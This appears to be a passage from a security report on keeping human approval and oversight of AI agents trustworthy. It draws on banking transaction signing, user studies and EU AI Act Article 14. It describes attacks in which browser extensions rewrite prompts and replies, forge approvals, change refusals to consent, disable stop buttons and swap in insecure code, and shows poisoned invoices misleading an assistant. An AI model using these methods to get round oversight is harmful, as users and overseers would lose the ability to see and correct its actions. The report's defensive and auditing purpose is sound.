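Several European banks therefore began to send the code by a separate route, together with the details of the transaction it would approve. The customer entered a transfer on the website, and the bank sent a text message such as "to send 140 USD to this account, enter this code". The bank wrote the message from the details it had received, so an altered account number would appear on the phone and give the customer a reason not to enter the code.

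Text messages have weaknesses. They stay on the phone until someone deletes them, and they can hold only 160 characters. Attackers also learned to infect both the phone and the computer. The Eurograbber attack of 2012 intercepted codes this way, and according to the Cambridge University Department of Engineering's *New system to combat online banking fraud*, it took more than €36 million from bank customers.

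The same article, which promotes a company that grew out of the university, describes a system called CrontoSign. The bank's website displays the transaction as a pattern of coloured dots that encodes a message of over 100 characters. The customer scans it with a phone app or a small separate device, which shows the payment and produces a six-digit code valid only for that payment. Hostile code in the browser can see the pattern but can't change the message inside it. Banks in Germany and Switzerland adopted the system.

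Checking every payment is tiresome, so *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services* (Weigold and Hiltgen, 2011) combines a trusted device with lists of approved payees. A payment to a payee on the list may not need confirming again. This would suit a browser agent that orders from the same few shops each week, provided that adding a payee to the list requires confirmation on the device.

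### What the card readers got wrong

From about 2007, British banks gave customers handheld card readers that produced codes from the customer's bank card and PIN. The design was secret, but Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson worked it out by recording and imitating the traffic between cards and readers. *Optimised to Fail* (2009) describes several mistakes they found that the designer of an approval step could easily repeat.

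NatWest's website gave the customer an eight-digit number to type into the reader. Four digits were random and four were the end of the payee's account number. The code did not cover the amount, so hostile software could raise a payment from £48 to £4,800 without another code. The customer copied the digits from the web page, and would notice a changed account only if they knew what the last four digits were for.

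Barclays did better, since its customers typed in both the account number and the amount. But the code included nothing fresh from the bank, so the bank could not tell when the customer had generated it. A criminal who tricked someone into generating a code could have saved it for later. A random number from the bank, valid for one payment, would have fixed this.

The codes were short because people had to type them. Each contained only part of the card's cryptographic result, 20 bits for NatWest and 17 for Barclays. A random guess at 17 bits succeeds about once in 131,000 (2¹⁷) attempts, which is safe only if the bank limits the number of tries. A phone that sends its approval over the internet can send a full signature and avoid this problem.

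The readers also showed anyone holding them whether the PIN was correct. Drimer and colleagues considered this negligent, because a mugger could use a reader to check a PIN without taking the victim to a cash machine. Some older devices responded to a wrong PIN only by producing a wrong code.

Finally, the readers contained no secrets, so anyone could write a program to do the same job on a computer with a card slot. Drimer and colleagues expected people to want such a program for convenience, although it would expose the card and the PIN to hostile software on the computer. An assistant company would make a similar mistake if it offered its approval app for the same laptop the assistant runs on.

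### What you see is what you sign

Engineers call the principle behind these systems "what you see is what you sign". The device that holds the signing key should show the details the user is approving, and its signature should cover exactly those details. A signature from a device without a screen proves only that somebody used the device.

The phrase "what you see is what you sign" is slightly too strong. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that people never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. A document might contain a field that changes with the date, or text in a colour that one program shows and another hides. Gühring describes an Austrian solution that allows only a simple document format with no moving or changing parts. An approval for an AI agent can use an even simpler format, with a fixed list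 of fields such as payee, amount and date, which leaves little room for two interpretations.

A signature can also be used against the person who made it. Drimer and colleagues worried that codes from card readers would shift the blame for fraud from banks to customers, as PINs had done in shops. Their group, the Cambridge Security Group, wrote in its summary that British cardholders had no statutory protection in online banking at the time. A signed approval for an agent's action would be similar evidence against the user. If the prompt had said only "Allow this action?", the user would be held responsible for something they never saw.

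### When the phone is the compromised device

Many banks have replaced their separate card readers with phone apps, but phones get malware too. Slides on phone banking from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (2024) outline an attack by the Android malware Copybara, which logs in to the victim's banking app, enters a payment and then removes the app.

Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *FIDO2 With Two Displays*, point out that showing each bank payment on the customer's phone protects against a hostile browser but not a hostile phone. An attacker who controls the phone needs only the customer's password, which a fake website might capture. The attacker can then log in from another computer, start a payment and confirm it on the phone, without involving the customer's computer.

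They propose a stricter rule, "one-out-of-two security", under which an attacker has to take over both devices to make a payment. Their system uses FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, in which a device proves its identity by signing a random challenge with a secret key. The user registers both the computer and the phone with the server, and each gets its own key. A transaction then works as follows:

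1. The user enters the transaction, *d*, on the computer, which sends it to the server.
2. The server returns a random challenge, *ch*. The user confirms, and the computer signs *ch*.
3. The server sends *d* and a second challenge, *ch′*, directly to the phone, which displays *d*.
4. If the details are right, the user confirms again, and the phone signs *ch′* together with *d*.
5. The server carries out *d* only if both signatures are valid.

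If hostile code in the browser changes *d* in the first step, the phone shows the altered version. A hostile phone can approve anything, but it can't produce the computer's signature. An attacker who has only the password can't produce the phone's approval or the computer's signature.

Hackenjos and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Their model assumes an attacker who can read, change and block everything on the network but can't break the cryptography. The proof also assumes that the user compares the details. If the user doesn't, the scheme still protects against fake websites and a hostile phone, but not against a hostile computer, because the user will approve whatever appears on the phone.

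Their prototype needed a FIDO2 feature that let a device display and sign a transaction's text. The first version of WebAuthn, the interface through which websites use FIDO2, included this feature, but the second version dropped it. Browsers did not support it either, so the researchers had to write their own phone app. An ordinary passkey confirmation today proves that the user was present and which website requested confirmation, but it does not describe the action.

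### Protecting the keyboard and the screen

A different line of research tries to make a compromised computer safe to use. *Fidelius* (2018) puts small trusted devices, or dongles, between the computer and its keyboard and screen. A protected program runs in an enclave, an area of the processor whose memory even the operating system can't read. The keyboard dongle encrypts what the user types so that only the enclave can read it, and sends a constant stream of encrypted data. The enclave also encrypts its output, which the display dongle draws over the ordinary picture. Nothing else on the computer can draw in the part of the screen reserved for trusted content.

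Lights on the dongles come on when the protection is active, and the user must not type secrets when they are off. The *Fidelius* paper acknowledges that people often ignore such lights. In its tests, protected pages had an acceptable delay and other pages had none. The bigger drawback is that the prototype relied on Intel's SGX enclaves, which Intel has since dropped from its processors for ordinary PCs.

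ProtectIOn, a 2020 design from ETH Zurich, uses a single trusted box instead of an enclave. The box sits between the computer and its screen, keyboard and mouse. When the user opens a protected form, the box draws the form over the computer's video output and sends the user's input to the server so that the computer can't alter it. ProtectIOn argues that protecting only the keyboard isn't enough, because hostile code can change what the screen shows and trick the user into typing the wrong thing.

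IntegriScreen, from the same year, needs no changes to the computer. The user puts a phone on a stand so that its camera can see the screen. While the user fills in a form, the phone reads the text and sends it to the server, which compares it with what the browser sent. If an extension alters a payment on its way out, the two versions differ. The system detected more than 98% of the attacks in its designers' tests. It works only if the phone stays pointed at the screen and its software reads the text correctly.

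All three are research prototypes, and websites would have to change to use them. One advantage over a banking app is that they protect a full-sized screen. *Fidelius* or ProtectIOn could in principle cover a whole conversation with an assistant, including a long reply. IntegriScreen could check a prompt as the user types it, though an extension that also changed the text on the screen would be harder to catch.

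### Confirmation on phones and in browsers

Google built some of these ideas into Android Protected Confirmation, introduced with Android 9 in 2018. An app supplies a short text, such as the details of a payment, and a protected part of the phone, separate from Android, takes over the screen to display it. The user approves by pressing a physical button, and the phone signs the text with a key that it uses only after such a confirmation. Malware that controls Android can request a confirmation, but it can't press the button or make the phone sign a different text from the one displayed.

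This is close to the ideal device for approving an agent's actions, and the Bern slides list it among the defences against banking malware. However, phone makers don't have to support it, so a company can't assume all its customers have it. A service could use it where it exists, and elsewhere use an ordinary app with a lower payment limit.

Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification that Chrome has supported since 2021, restores for payments the transaction confirmation that WebAuthn lost. When a shop's or bank's page asks the browser to confirm a payment, the browser displays the payee and amount in its own window, and the user approves with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The resulting signature covers the payee, the amount and a challenge from the server.

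A content script may be able to change the details that the page passes to the browser, but the window would then show the changed payee. The bank also has to compare the signed details with the payment it is about to make. Because the window appears on the same computer, the method doesn't protect against malware outside the browser. It also covers only payments, so an assistant can't use it to ask whether to delete a folder.

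### Signed mandates for agents

Payment companies face a new difficulty with AI agents, because the software that places the order isn't the person who pays. Google's answer was the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It is based on "mandates", which are signed records of what the user has authorised. In the first published version, 0.1, there were two main kinds for the user to sign:

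- A cart mandate is for when the user is present. It lists the exact items, the price and the seller, and the user signs it before the payment.
- An intent mandate is for when the user is away. It sets conditions in advance, such as "buy two tickets if they cost less than £100", and the agent may act within them.

A third record shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved. In a dispute, the parties can compare the purchase with what the user signed.

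The cart mandate has the same structure as a bank's transaction code, and it also depends on a trustworthy display. The signature proves that the user's key signed a particular shopping cart, but it doesn't prove that the user saw that cart. If an ordinary web page displays the cart, an extension could show one cart while the user signs another.

An intent mandate is riskier because the user doesn't see the final purchase. Precise limits on the price, the seller and the date reduce the possible harm. A mandate to "book something nice for the weekend" would give the agent, or anyone who can influence it, a lot of freedom. If hostile code alters the request before the user signs, the user will sign a valid mandate for something they didn't request.

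### A £480 payment

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a £480 invoice from Marsh Plumbing. The assistant reads the invoice and displays the proposed payment on a web page. When the user clicks "Continue", the page sends the proposal to the user's bank. A hostile extension changes the account number in that message to the attacker's, while the page still shows the name Marsh Plumbing.

The bank stores the payment it received, which names the attacker's account. It creates a one-time random number, *N*, that expires after five minutes, and sends the payment and *N* to the user's phone over a separate connection. The phone shows "Pay £480.00 to J. Hart, account 5520 8813, a new payee". The name comes from the bank's records, not the web page. The user expected to pay Marsh Plumbing, so they refuse.

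Had the details been right, the user would have approved and the phone would have signed a message, *m*, made up of the payee, the account, the amount, the currency and *N*. Before it pays, the bank checks that:

1. the signature on *m* belongs to the phone the user registered;
2. the payee, account, amount and currency in *m* match the payment it is about to make;
3. *N* is the number it issued for this payment, has not expired, and has never come back before.

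The table shows what happens if hostile code acts at other points.

| What the hostile code does | What the phone shows | Where the change is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the payee only on the web page | The plumber | The page and the phone disagree, but the payment is correct |
| Changes the payee in the page's message to the bank | The attacker's account | The user can refuse on the phone |
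| Presses "Allow" on the web page | A request that still needs an answer | The bank waits for a signature |
| Changes the payment after the approval | Nothing new | The second check fails |
| Sends an old approval again | Nothing | The third check fails |
| Starts a payment of its own | A payment the user didn't ask for | The user can refuse on the phone |
| Changes the invoice or the prompt before the assistant reads it | The attacker's account | Only if the user compares it with a reliable copy |

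In the last row, the extension edits the invoice in the user's webmail before the assistant opens it. The assistant reads the attacker's account number and proposes a payment to it. The page, the bank and the phone all have the same payment details, the signature is valid and *N* is fresh. Approval authenticity holds because the user approved this payment, but the assistant proposed it based on false information.

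Hackenjos and colleagues recognise this limit in their scheme. They recommend that transaction details either be self-explanatory or be comparable with a known safe value, and mention real banking attacks in which criminals altered digital invoices. Here the name J. Hart might make the user suspicious. A more careful attacker would open an account in a name like Marsh Plumbing Services, so that only the account number differed. The user would have to check that number against a paper invoice or an earlier payment, or by phoning the plumber.

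The amount is easier to protect, since most people remember roughly what they owe. A change from £480 to £4,800 would probably stand out on the phone, even if the altered invoice showed the same figure. A saved list of payees would help protect the account number. If the user had paid the plumber before, the words "new payee" would be a warning.

The same design works for other actions, such as sharing a file, if the server that carries out the action writes the description, rather than the assistant or the page.

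### Actions short enough to confirm

This method suits payments because a few fields describe a payment completely and the user knows what they should contain. Most exchanges between a user and an assistant aren't like that. An 800-word answer has about 4,800 characters, enough to fill 30 text messages of 160 characters or about 48 CrontoSign messages of 100 characters. Few users would compare them line by line with the text on the laptop.

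Gühring described the same problem with database lookups in 2006. Users need to know that the answer is genuine, but it is usually too long for a second channel designed for short messages, and he was unsure whether a second channel could secure such systems at all.

If the assistant's server signs a hash of each reply, that doesn't by itself prove that the user is seeing the reply the server sent. A phone could check the signature, but the user also needs to know whether the words on the laptop's screen match the signed hash. Unless a camera reads the screen, as in IntegriScreen, only software on the laptop can check this, and hostile code on the laptop could report a false match, as it could with DOMtegrity.

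Long messages also cause trouble when they are part of an action. If an agent sends a 300-word email, the phone can show the recipients, the subject and the names of any attachments. The text would take several screens, and one altered sentence in the middle might matter more than everything else. A company could require users to read such messages in full on the phone before sending them, which might be reasonable for a contract but not for a dozen routine emails a day. Users may also not read short confirmations carefully.

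For a long, important answer, such as medical or legal advice, the simplest check is still to open the conversation on the user's phone. But if an extension on the laptop altered the question, the answer will already be wrong.

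## Testing whether human oversight survives a tampered interface

A confirmation on a separate phone works only if the user reads it, and most of what an assistant does never reaches a phone at all. Companies rely instead on human oversight, in which a person watches the assistant and steps in when something goes wrong. Oversight works only if four conditions hold:

1. The person sees what the assistant did or is about to do.
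2. The person notices what is wrong with it.
3. The person can send a correction, such as a refusal, a new instruction or a click on the stop button.
4. The correction reaches the assistant's server unchanged.

Suppose an employee asks a browser agent to email a contract to a client, and the agent picks the wrong file. To correct the mistake, the employee has to see the file name in the agent's approval request, realise it is wrong and type "No, attach the signed version". The agent's server then has to receive that reply. The table shows how hostile code in the page can interfere at each step.

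| Condition | Tampering that defeats it | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the action | Rewriting the reply or the request on the screen; deleting a warning | The page shows the right file name while the agent attaches another file |
| The person notices the fault | Making a change that is visible but looks ordinary | An altered prompt makes the agent propose "contract-7b" instead of "contract-7d" |
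| The person can send a correction | Hiding the stop button or discarding the click | The employee clicks "Stop", and nothing leaves the browser |
| The correction arrives unchanged | Altering the message, or sending a forged approval after it | The employee types "No", and the server receives "Yes, go ahead" |

Harvesting violates none of these conditions. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* describes a Perplexity case in which users got the answer they expected and had nothing to correct.

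Oversight works only if four steps succeed in turn. The person must see the action (with probability *s*), then notice the fault (*n*), then be able to send a correction (*c*), and the correction must arrive intact (*a*). The chance that oversight works is therefore *s* × *n* × *c* × *a*. On a clean computer *s*, *c* and *a* should all be close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on *n*, which researchers have found is often low even without an attack. An attacker can defeat oversight by bringing any one of the four close to zero.

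### What programmers noticed

The most direct evidence comes from a user study that Ryu and colleagues ran between November 2024 and May 2025 to test their two attacks on ChatGPT. One group used an account whose altered Custom Instructions made ChatGPT write insecure code, so participants could see that code in the chat. The other group used a browser with the clipboard-swapping extension, so they could see the insecure code only after pasting it.

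Each participant had to use ChatGPT for two Python programming tasks. One was the server side of a website that stores visitors' comments in a database and retrieves the latest five. The other was a program that encrypts and decrypts dialogue. Participants submitted their answers by pasting them into a web page. They had no time limit, and most spent about half an hour on the tasks. The researchers then checked the submitted code for the planted weaknesses with CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, and reviewed irregular cases by hand.

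Seven of the eight people who worked with the altered Custom Instructions submitted code with both planted weaknesses, as did ten of the thirteen who worked with the extension. Together that is 17 of 21, or 81%. Some of the other three in the extension group may have avoided submitting both by chance, because the extension did not swap the code in every answer.

When a questionnaire afterwards asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or noteworthy, only two reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. One wrote that ChatGPT's website was not using HTTPS, but still submitted insecure code. The other thought the pasted text was left over from the previous participant, and submitted clean code.

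Although none of the 21 people recognised the attack, other programmers might. If a share *p* of similar programmers would recognise it, the chance that none of 21 does so is (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 13%, so at the 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 13%. Even a much lower rate could expose a large campaign. If 1% of victims recognised the attack, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 did so. That would help other people, but not the victims who had already missed it.

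Thirteen of the 21 participants said they had "rarely" or "never" considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious. The more often participants had considered this, the fewer weaknesses they missed (r = −0.44, p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that awareness helps. A rank-based test of the same relationship gave p = 0.06, and the researchers tested nine factors. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The researchers also asked the question after the tasks, so the experiment may have influenced the answers.

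Knowing that ChatGPT makes ordinary mistakes was almost uncorrelated with the result (r = −0.07), although 17 of the 21 participants had at least probably considered that possibility. Programming expertise was only weakly correlated with the result (r = −0.14, p = 0.53).

The study was also small, and most participants were graduate students with formal security training, so other programmers might do better or worse. Every participant faced one of the two attacks, so there was no comparison group without an attack. That probably matters little, because in the researchers' separate tests ChatGPT wrote flawed database and encryption code only when they planted instructions to do so. The participants also lacked the code review and automated tests that many companies use.

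The researchers used GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model might resist altered Custom Instructions better, but the clipboard swap doesn't depend on ChatGPT's behavior, because the insecure code comes from the attacker's own model.

### Missing signs and ignored warnings

Insecure code is hard to spot, even for someone who is looking for it. Ryu and colleagues planted 13 kinds of weakness in their wider tests, and point out that a reviewer has to know all of them while an attacker needs only one. Most bank customers failed a much easier task in an older experiment, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007).

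The researchers asked 67 customers of one bank to do simple tasks online, such as looking up the date of their last statement. A program on the laptop altered the bank's pages before the browser displayed them, so that each login looked less safe than the one before. The researchers recorded whether each customer still entered the password, leaving out the few cases they couldn't verify.

| What the researchers changed | Customers who still entered their password |
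|---|---|
| Removed the lock icon and "https" | 63 of 63 |
| Replaced the customer's personal picture, which the bank told customers to check for, with a maintenance notice | 58 of 60 |
| Replaced the login page with a full-page warning | 30 of 57 |

Some participants played an invented customer, and others used their own accounts. Of those with their own money at stake, 8 of 22 (36%) went past the full-page warning, compared with 22 of 35 role players (63%). Telling role players that their character cared about security didn't make them more careful.

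Nearly all the participants were students, and browsers have changed a lot since Internet Explorer 6. The order of the changes was also fixed, so people may have grown suspicious by the time they saw the warning. But the main result agrees with other work from the period, such as *Why Phishing Works*, in which 23% of participants never looked at the browser's security signs. People can react to a warning in front of them but rarely notice that a familiar sign has disappeared, and an extension can exploit this by deleting an assistant's warning from the page.

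### How carefully people approve requests

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent is working against them. Each of 303 participants completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to emails, with an agent that the researchers had compromised through its documents, memory or tools. The researchers did not tamper with the interface, so the results show how well people notice faults when the screen is accurate.

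The researchers compared three kinds of warning. With a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants reported anything unusual, including those who were unsure, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. With a reminder beside each reply, 20% reported something unusual. With an alert that interrupted the task and required a response, 25% did. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. IT professionals did slightly worse than other participants.

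Interruptions helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the alert raised the share of participants who caught the attack from about 10% to 50%, but in an email task only from about 9% to 15%. Participants who missed the attack despite seeing warnings often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

The interrupting alert would be less useful against tampering in the browser, because the system has to recognise suspicious output before it can show an alert, and it can't recognise a change made after the reply has left the server.

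Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, get many permission prompts and approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do examine some things.

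A controlled experiment better shows how much attention people pay to permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

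The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. Schechter and colleagues' results suggest that people would be somewhat more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low detection rate, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the sample is large, and if the true rate were twice as high, people would still miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

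The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so it could make up for people's poor attention. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check decides whether the user authorised an action by reading the user's messages and the agent's proposed steps. It ignores web pages and other content the agent has read, which protects it from hostile text in them. But a message forged by an extension looks like one of the user's own, so the check would presumably accept it as permission. The check therefore improves the second condition but still depends on the fourth.

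Anthropic's fixed prohibitions are more robust. For example, the check should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, whatever the user's messages contain. This protection holds even when a message is forged, as long as the hostile code can't also switch the mode off.

### What an approval proves

A stronger version of Weizman's argument about logged-in sessions is that an approval given through a screen that can be altered proves nothing. The server's record does look the same whether the user clicked, an extension simulated the click, or the user clicked on a request whose wording an extension had changed. If the company and the user later disagree about who approved an action, the record can't show who is right.

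Evidence from computers with no hostile code can also support the position. Users approve about 97% of ordinary requests, and the testers approved about 86% of dangerous ones, so approval is only slightly more likely for an acceptable action than for a dangerous one. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups, but it suggests that a click is poor evidence of careful consent.

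Approval steps on the page are still useful because most sessions contain no tampering, and in those sessions they catch some of the agent's own mistakes, such as a plan based on a misreading of the request. A company can reasonably keep them for that purpose, provided it doesn't treat them as proof that the user approved an action or as a defence against hostile code.

Others would reply that the risk is acceptable, for three reasons. One is that the attacker must first get onto the user's computer. This reduces the number of people at risk, but in the Urban VPN case an ordinary update turned a program users already had into a hostile one. An attacker who alters Custom Instructions needs only a stolen login. Ryu and colleagues cite a report by the security company Cisco Talos that attackers used valid accounts in 26% of the incidents it handled in 2023.

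The second reason is that banks accept the same risk, since millions of people bank through browsers with extensions installed, but this supports approval on the page only for low-stakes actions. Banks let customers view a balance in the browser, but after attackers began altering transfers there, many banks moved payment confirmation to a separate device. A bank also knows the exact amount of a fraudulent transfer and can often refund it, while the harm from an altered medical answer may never be discovered.

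The third reason is that the server keeps records, so somebody can find the problem later. This works well for altered replies, because the server has the genuine version, but badly for altered prompts and forged approvals, which the server records as the user's own. Only the user's memory or a screen recording would reveal the tampering, and few people remember the exact wording of a request from last month.

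Later review can also examine the code instead of the conversation. CodeQL and manual review found the weaknesses that 17 participants in Ryu and colleagues' study had missed, so a company that checks code before using it might have caught them too. Ryu and colleagues caution that tools like CodeQL either miss flaws or raise many false alarms, and that someone with the right knowledge must interpret the alerts. A programmer can't safely ask the compromised assistant to fix the code.

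Both positions are therefore partly right, and which one applies depends mostly on whether the company can undo the action. Later review is a reasonable safeguard for a draft report or code that hasn't gone live, but it comes too late for a payment, a deleted archive or an email to a competitor.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The requirement does not cover ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

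The Article's detailed requirements match the four conditions fairly well. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, which covers seeing and noticing. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system with a button or similar procedure, which covers sending a correction and having it arrive.

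Article 14 doesn't mention extensions or altered screens. A provider could argue that supplying a stop button meets the requirement, and that tampering with the button in the customer's browser is a cybersecurity matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act covers cybersecurity in a separate article, and that oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. But a stop button that an extension can disable hardly allows a person to oversee the system "effectively". An auditor would do well to test the interface under both articles rather than wait for a court to decide.

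The Article lets a provider build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the customer to put in place. For example, the provider could specify that the customer must block browser extensions on the system's website. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If the two people use different computers, they could discover that a screen has been altered, unless the organisation has installed the same hostile extension on both.

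These rules don't yet apply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

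Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### A test for auditors

An auditor can test oversight directly by planting harmless changes and checking what happens to them. The organisation needs a small browser extension that works only in marked test conversations, uses invented data and expires after the test. The table gives an example for each kind of change.

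| Planted change | What the screen shows | What the server records | What the person could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: asks for five points instead of three | A request for three points and an answer with five | A request for five points | The answer doesn't match the request |
| Reply: changes the room of an invented meeting | Room 6 | Room 4 | The room differs from the calendar |
| Approval: hides the true recipient of a test file | "Share with test account A" | Share with test account B | A second device, if there is one, shows account B |
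| Refusal: turns "No" into "Yes" for a dummy task | "No" | "Yes" | The agent carries on after a refusal |
| Stop button: discards the click during a dummy task | A click on "Stop" | No request to stop | The task keeps running |

The auditor should first run the test without participants. If the organisation blocks extensions on the assistant's site, the test extension should fail to make any of these changes, and that route passes the test. If a change succeeds, the auditor checks whether it can be reconstructed from the server's record, opened on a clean device. A prompt change will usually fail this check unless there is an independent copy of what the user typed, such as a screen recording.

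The second part involves employees doing ordinary work. It needs some care to be fair to them and to produce useful figures:

1. Get approval from management and, where the law or the workplace requires it, from staff representatives. Tell staff that such tests happen, but not when or what to look for.
2. Plant one change per person. Someone who has just caught a change will look harder for the next, so a second result from the same person shouldn't count as a separate observation.
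3. Put approval changes late in a session as well as early, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer after 50 prompts.
4. Leave some sessions unchanged. Without them, the auditor can't distinguish a careful employee from one who reports something odd every time.
5. Record what appeared on the screen, what the server received and what the person did, and then ask a neutral question. Li and colleagues asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?"
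6. Explain the test to each participant afterwards and remove the extension.

Schechter and colleagues deceived participants only into thinking they were less secure than they really were, which is a useful rule for tests like these. Their program always kept a secure connection to the bank, even while the page looked unsafe. An auditor can't follow the rule completely, because a tampered screen has to look normal, but can still serve its purpose by making sure that no planted change exposes real data or causes a real action.

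The comparison should record separately whether the person stopped the action, reported something odd, and recognised tampering. The participant with the strange paste in Ryu and colleagues' study stopped the harm and reported something odd without recognising an attack. Stopping the action matters most for safety, while reports help with finding the extension and protecting other users.

### Sample sizes and pass marks

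Hostile code either can or can't press a given button, so the part of the test without human participants needs only a few trials for each combination of browser and settings. One planted change that gets through without leaving evidence counts as a failure. The same applies to corrections, so if one refusal reaches the server as a "yes", the organisation shouldn't rely on refusals sent through the page.

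People vary, so the part with employees needs more trials. Suppose the organisation wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its staff catch at least 90% of planted changes. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance that all *n* people caught theirs would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. The organisation therefore passes if all 29 people catch the change. It can allow one miss if it decides beforehand to test more people.

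| Catch rate to be shown | People needed, with no misses | People needed, with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The auditor has to choose the number of people to test before starting. Testing 29 people, finding one miss and then adding 17 more would give the organisation two chances to pass and lower the confidence below 95%.

The right pass mark depends on what else protects the action. When an action is irreversible and only the person's attention can stop it, 90% is a modest requirement. The organisation may not need a pass mark for drafts that a colleague will check anyway. The test should also limit false alarms in unchanged sessions, because the security team will soon stop answering staff who raise them in a third of those sessions.

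On the published evidence, most organisations would fail the 90% test for approvals on a web page. If 60 employees each got a planted approval request and 9 refused, the refusal rate would be 15%, and the true rate would probably be between about 8% and 26%. That sample would be large enough to show that attention alone isn't protecting these actions.

There is little evidence that training helps. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack in the groups with reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't test whether those people caught more attacks later. An organisation can check whether training or a new alert works by running the test on two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% to 30%, it would need about 105 people in each group.

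The more promising change is to move the approval to a phone that shows details from the server, as banks do with transfers. The auditor can test this in the same way, with the test extension altering the request on the laptop while the phone displays the true recipient. If 29 new participants all refuse, the organisation has met its 90% target. If several approve without reading, they will have given a genuine signature for the wrong action, so the organisation should shorten the phone's message or stop the agent from taking that action.

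The results cover only the changes the auditor planted. A real attacker would choose a change that fits the conversation better than an invented meeting room does, so a pass is less informative than a failure. Assistants and extensions update themselves, so the auditor should repeat the part without participants after each major update. The auditor could repeat the part with employees yearly, with different changes each time, because people will talk about the previous ones.
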